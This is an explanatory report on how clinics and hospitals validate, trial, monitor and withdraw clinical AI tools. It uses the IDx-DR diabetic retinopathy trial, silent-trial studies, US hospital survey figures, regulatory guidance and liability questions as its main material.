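IDx-DR was the first AI system that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised to make a diagnosis without a clinician reading the image. It looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness, in photographs that ordinary clinic staff take. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested it on 900 people with diabetes at 10 primary care sites. Before the trial, they set the minimum performance it had to reach, with input from the FDA.

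| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Level the trial had to rule out | 75% | 77.5% |
| Level the researchers assumed when planning | 85% | 82.5% |
| Result | 87.2% | 90.7% |
| 95% confidence interval | 81.8–91.2% | 88.3–92.7% |

According to the abstract, the system exceeded its endpoints of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. The whole confidence interval for specificity is above 82.5%. The observed sensitivity is above 85%, but the lower limit of its interval is 81.8%. The trial therefore showed that sensitivity is above 75%, as its statistical test was designed to do, but not that it is above 85%. If the true sensitivity is 87.2%, proving that it exceeds 85% would take about 2,000 people with the disease, and the trial had 198.

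In other respects the trial is a good model. An outside contractor held the locked software, so the company, which paid for the study, could not adjust it during the trial. The researchers also checked what the results would be if the software had been wrong about all 40 people without a completed reference reading. Sensitivity would have been 80.7%, with a lower limit of 76.7%, still above 75%.

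The system could not read the images of another 33 people, 10 of whom had the disease. If a practice counted those 10 as missed, sensitivity would be 83%. If it referred all 33 to an eye specialist, sensitivity would be 88%, and specificity would fall from 89.5% to 86%.

An almost identical version had reached 97% sensitivity in a laboratory test. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop partly to a better reference standard and to photographs taken by staff with four hours' training. Sensitivity also varies with the grading standard, ranging from 79% to 91% in a Dutch study, according to *Diabetic Retinopathy Detection*. A practice would still have had good reason to adopt the system, because fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as they should.

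### Seven steps to full use

The next table sets out one way to organise the decision.

| Step | Who decides | What stops the process |
|---|---|---|
| Written requirement | The clinicians who will use the tool, with a manager | They can't name a problem the tool would solve, or agree on a floor |
| Vendor evidence | A clinician, an IT specialist and a buyer | The vendor has no figures for similar patients, or its figures are clearly below the floor |
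| Local validation | The same group, with a statistician | The lower confidence limit is below the floor |
| Edge-case set | The clinicians who wrote the cases | The tool fails a no-failure case |
| Silent trial | The head of department and the IT lead | Data arrive late or incomplete, or results are clearly worse than in validation |
| Limited use | The head of department and a safety lead | Clinicians do no better with the tool, or it causes a serious error |
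| Full use | The hospital's AI committee or a senior executive | A limit in the monitoring plan is reached |

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a US nonprofit that develops guidance for health organisations, has a similar sequence. Its *Assurance Reporting Checklist (ARC) for Trustworthy Health AI* (2024) has checkpoints at the planning stage, before a pilot, before full use and at intervals afterwards. At each one, a "reporter" collects the evidence and a "reviewer" decides whether it meets the criteria. Separating these roles is worthwhile even in a small practice, because someone who has spent six months introducing a tool will find it hard to reject.

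Local validation usually starts with old records, because the outcomes are already known. The clinic should use consecutive patients, or at least include the ACS patients whom GPs first sent home, because testing only the patients whom GPs recognised leaves out the hardest cases. The tool must also be given only the information staff had when the patient arrived, since a note added after the hospital's diagnosis could reveal that diagnosis. If an AI judge grades any of the results, the clinic has to validate the judge first.

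A silent trial runs the tool on live patients while hiding its output from the clinicians treating them. It can reveal faults that old records don't. *The silent trial* describes a model that predicts which infants with a swollen kidney have a blockage. Its AUC fell from 0.90 before the silent trial to 0.50 during it, which is no better than chance. The team found that the infants' ages, the side of the blocked kidney and the image format had changed. After corrections, the AUC was 0.85 to 0.91 in two further sets of silent-trial data.

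A silent trial also tests whether the necessary data arrive reliably, how long the tool takes and how many alerts it produces, as *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* points out. The trial can't show whether the tool helps doctors make better decisions or save time, because they never see its output.

Silent trials of tools that predict when hospital patients will deteriorate lasted from two weeks to 10 months, averaging 4.4 months, according to *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence*. In 4.4 months, the chest-pain clinic would see about 880 patients, 44 of them with ACS. The clinic could then measure specificity to within about 3 percentage points. But if the tool caught 43 of the 44 ACS cases, its true sensitivity could still be as low as 88%. The clinic therefore needs the old records to test sensitivity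 and the silent trial mainly to test everything else.

*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 silent trials and no formal guidelines for running one. Nearly all the trials reported measures such as AUC, but far fewer took the important step of checking the tool's output against what clinicians on site found. The leader of a project that is writing guidance wants silent trials to become mandatory, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*. A mandate would make most sense for tools that affect urgent care, since a trial of several months is a heavy requirement for software that only formats letters.

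The clinic also needs a rule for patients the tool flags but the GP sends home. A doctor who isn't treating them could review these cases the same day and call back anyone in danger. The trial is then not completely silent, because the tool's output can affect care, but few clinicians would be comfortable leaving such warnings unread for months.

In **limited use**, clinicians see the output for the first time. The clinic might switch the tool on for two of its GPs, or on alternate weeks, and compare referrals made with and without it. The deterioration review found that these small trials lasted 10 months on average. Every team that reported fewer deaths had run one, though this may only mean that teams without a trial couldn't measure deaths.

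### What to do with mixed results

Suppose the tool catches 94 of the 100 past ACS patients, two short of the pass mark, and its specificity is 72%, well above the required 60%. Four of the six misses were among the 12 patients with pacemakers, which change the heart tracing. The clinic has four options.

- **Restrict the population.** Without the pacemaker patients, the tool caught 86 of 88, and the lower confidence limit is about 92%. The restriction makes medical sense, but the clinic chose it after seeing the errors. Almost any tool will pass if testers can remove the patients it got wrong, so the clinic should confirm the result on new patients. Staff also need a reliable way to keep people with pacemakers out.
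- **Move the cut-off.** The tool has specificity to spare, so a lower cut-off might catch 97 of the 100 and still clear 65% of healthy patients. Because the clinic would be fitting the cut-off to these 100 patients, it again needs new ones. It should also ask whether the vendor supports the new setting.
- **Require human review.** GPs could reassess every patient the tool clears. If they caught a third of its misses, the six would become four. Reviewers add most when they know something the tool doesn't, such as how ill the patient looks.
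- **Refuse.** This is the right choice if the errors have no pattern, no cut-off meets both minimums, and patients already get adequate care without the tool.

The last condition is the main difference between the polyp tools and the tuberculosis software. The clinic should put an end date on any conditional approval, because a temporary exception can easily become permanent without one.

### How often hospitals test their tools

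The newest national figures on testing come from the United States. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analyses a 2024 survey by the American Hospital Association. The table covers hospitals that used predictive AI, such as risk scores.

| What the hospital evaluated | At least some models | All or most models | Respondent didn't know |
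|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% | 15% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% | 21% |
| Performance after launch | 79% | 58% | 18% |

Few hospitals in the survey said they did no testing. But the respondent was usually the chief information officer, and if that person doesn't know whether anyone has checked the models, the clinicians using them probably don't either. The survey also doesn't show how good the tests were, since a hospital that ran a model on 30 old records could report that it had tested the model.

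Testing seems to be spreading. The share of hospitals that evaluated all or most of their models for accuracy rose from 63% in 2023 to 71% in 2024, and for bias from 44% to 57%. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* covers an analysis of 2023 data with similar figures, 61% for accuracy and 44% for bias, and specifies that hospitals used their own data.

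These figures are out of date for AI scribes and other tools that write text. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, report that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, up from 32% a year earlier. They give no figures on testing, so it is unclear whether testing has kept up with adoption.

In Healthcare Innovation's *Survey*, a small survey of health system executives, 23 of 25 said they evaluate outside tools before using them, but only 11 had a data platform or other environment for doing so. Some ran formal test cases with the vendor, and others ran only a limited pilot. Some said testing is difficult when the AI is part of a larger product or can't easily run on their own data.

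### What small sites can do

Small, rural and independent hospitals are less likely to use predictive AI, and those that use it are less likely to test it locally. In 2024, 37% of independent hospitals used it, compared with 86% of hospitals in larger groups. CHAI had planned a national network of laboratories to test AI tools before hospitals used them, which would have helped small sites most. It scrapped the plan, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*.

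A small clinic can reach the 100 ACS patients it needs by pooling data with neighbouring clinics, for example with five clinics contributing 20 patients each. The clinics should all use the same version of the tool and the same cut-off. They should also check whether missed cases cluster at one site, since an old ECG machine there could be the cause.

A clinic could also rely on a full validation at a similar clinic and test only what differs. It could run the tool on its own edge cases and a few hundred ordinary patients, then check that the tool reads the clinic's tracings and flags about the expected share of people. This wouldn't measure sensitivity, but it would reveal many technical faults. CHAI expects that smaller organisations may need outside experts for some parts of its checklist. It also offers free materials, including *AI Governance in Community Health* (2026), a guide for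 community health centres.

A clinic that can't do any of this can still wait until a larger clinic nearby has used the tool for a year, then ask for that clinic's results.

### Guidance and regulation

The American Medical Association (AMA) and CHAI both tell clinicians what to examine, but neither sets a general minimum. In its evaluation guide, updated in February 2026, the AMA states that it does not define appropriate risk-taking for any clinical setting. It instead gives clinicians questions to ask, such as whether the vendor validated the tool on recent data and who will monitor it. In June 2026 the AMA adopted a policy of working with specialty societies, regulators and developers on standards for validating decision-support tools.

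CHAI published joint guidance in September 2025 with the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals. According to *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), a commentary in the medical journal JAMA, hospitals should ask vendors for data on bias, test tools on local data and audit them regularly for bias. In 2026 CHAI added detailed playbooks, and the Joint Commission launched a certification for responsible use of AI (Healthcare Innovation, *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*). The certificate covers the organisation and does not assess individual products or uses, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman (2026), so a certified hospital can still have a tool that performs badly.

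Regulators in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union mainly require the maker of a medical AI product to show that it is safe and performs as claimed. They do not set one minimum sensitivity or specificity for all medical AI.

In the United States, the requirements depend on the FDA route. Most AI devices take the 510(k) route, but the AMA explains that the FDA does not review some lower-risk software before sale. A new type of device, such as IDx-DR in 2018, goes through the De Novo route, in which the FDA sets special controls for that type. The performance minimums in the IDx-DR trial applied only to that trial.

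In the European Union, makers of medical devices must support their claims with a clinical evaluation, and an independent body checks most diagnostic software. The EU's AI Act of 2024 also requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the maker must state in the instructions. Lawmakers have since been revising when and how these duties apply to medical devices, so a buyer should ask the vendor which ones already apply. British device law requires a product to perform as its maker intends, and in England the NHS's clinical safety standards also apply.

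Under all three systems, a legally sold tool may fall short of a clinic's minimum performance. If a maker claims 85% sensitivity and proves that claim, it has done what the regulator asked, even if the clinic needs 95%.

Clinicians may also have legal duties. According to the AMA, a US rule against discrimination in health care, finalised in 2024, requires physicians to make "reasonable efforts" to identify and reduce discriminatory harm from algorithms. A clinic that has tested a tool separately on women, older people and ethnic minorities would find it much easier to show that it had made such efforts.

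### Retesting and withdrawal

A passing result applies only to the version of the tool and the group of patients tested. The clinic should retest after the vendor updates the model, staff replace the ECG machine, or the patient mix clearly changes, such as when the clinic takes on a contract to cover nursing homes.

After an update, the clinic can run the old and new versions on the same 100 ACS patients and review each case where they disagree. It should also rerun the edge cases and add some new patients, in case the vendor has used the old ones for training. The clinic needs advance notice of the update to do this. A market-research press release, Newswire's *AI Governance Helps Hospitals Turn Stalled Pilots Into Fast-Track ROI*, reports that a growing group of vendors accept contracts that require notice of changes, let the hospital stay on a fixed version, and provide for retesting after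 major updates. The publisher has an interest in sounding optimistic, but these terms are sensible to ask for.

Performance sometimes declines without an update, so the clinic also needs limits for routine use. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found limited evidence on how organisations actually monitor, adapt and retire models, so the clinic has little published experience to draw on when setting these limits. The limits below are invented examples for a clinic that sees 200 patients with chest pain a month.

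| What the clinic counts | Investigate | Switch the tool off |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients flagged in a month (43% expected) | Below 36% or above 50% | If the clinic finds no harmless explanation within a week |
| ACS patients the tool missed in six months, out of about 60 | 3 | 4 or more |
| Patients for whom the tool gave no answer in a month | More than 5% | More than 15% |
| Results based on another patient's data | | 1, until the vendor has fixed the cause |

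The share of patients flagged is useful because the clinic knows it immediately, while it takes six weeks to find out who had ACS. A sudden drop could mean that patients are healthier or that the software has changed.

The limit of four misses balances the risk of switching off a good tool against the risk of keeping a bad one. A tool whose sensitivity is still 98% would reach the limit in about 3% of six-month periods, while one whose sensitivity had fallen to 90% would reach it in about 86%. If the limit were two misses, the clinic would switch off a tool with 98% sensitivity in about a third of six-month periods.

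Counting misses means following up the patients whom the tool cleared, including those the GP referred anyway, because a miss that the GP catches is still a failure of the tool, even if the patient is safe. For some other tools, good care makes errors harder to count. If a sepsis alert leads doctors to treat a patient early and the patient never becomes seriously ill, the alert can look like a false alarm.

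A single clinic will see few serious errors, so it should also report them to others. ECRI, a US patient safety organisation, opened its reporting network to AI errors in August 2026 (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). Five clinics that each see one strange result may all dismiss it, but someone who reads all five reports might notice the pattern.

Before switching on an AI tool, a clinic should make sure that it can still operate without the tool. A clinic that has dismissed its triage nurse, for example, will be very reluctant to withdraw a triage tool, even when its monitoring plan requires doing so.

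### Who is liable when a tool fails

Suppose the tool clears a man with chest pain, the GP sends him home, and he dies of a heart attack. His family could blame the GP, the clinic or the vendor. The question of who is liable became more prominent in the United States in November 2026, when the AMA published a brief on it. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the brief sets out distinct responsibilities for physicians, developers and healthcare organisations. The AMA considers it unfair to rely on doctors to prevent harm from these tools, because doctors have little say in how the tools are built and introduced.

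The AMA represents physicians and has an obvious interest in this position. It has also asked the US government to limit physicians' liability for AI errors. Its argument is still reasonable. A GP can't see the training data, usually doesn't choose the cut-off, and may not know that an update has changed it. Doctors who review AI drafts also miss many errors, so always holding the doctor responsible wouldn't prevent much harm.

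The argument is weaker when the GP had information that the tool lacked. If the man was grey and sweating, the GP should have sent him to hospital whatever the tool's output. Limiting physicians' liability too far could also make them less careful about checking. Each party should therefore be responsible for what it controls: the vendor for the model and for honest figures, the clinic for local testing, the cut-off and monitoring, and the GP for judging the patient.

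A written performance minimum could help or hurt the clinic in a dispute. It shows that the clinic considered the risk and tested for it. But if the clinic's own validation found a sensitivity of 84% against a minimum of 90%, and it used the tool anyway, the family's lawyer will want the document as evidence. Published guidance may have a similar effect. Baker Donelson's *AI Governance in Health Care* describes the partnership between CHAI and the Joint Commission as "A New Standard of Care". Courts don't have to agree, but a hospital that skipped local testing could find it harder to argue that skipping it was normal practice.

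Contracts can settle part of the question in advance. The maker of IDx-DR accepts liability by contract, which *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls exceptional but which suits a tool that makes the diagnosis by itself. A vendor whose tool only advises a GP is unlikely to accept that much liability, but the clinic can still ask it to guarantee the figures it quoted, pay for retesting after an update, and let the clinic end the contract without penalty if the tool falls below the clinic's minimum performance.
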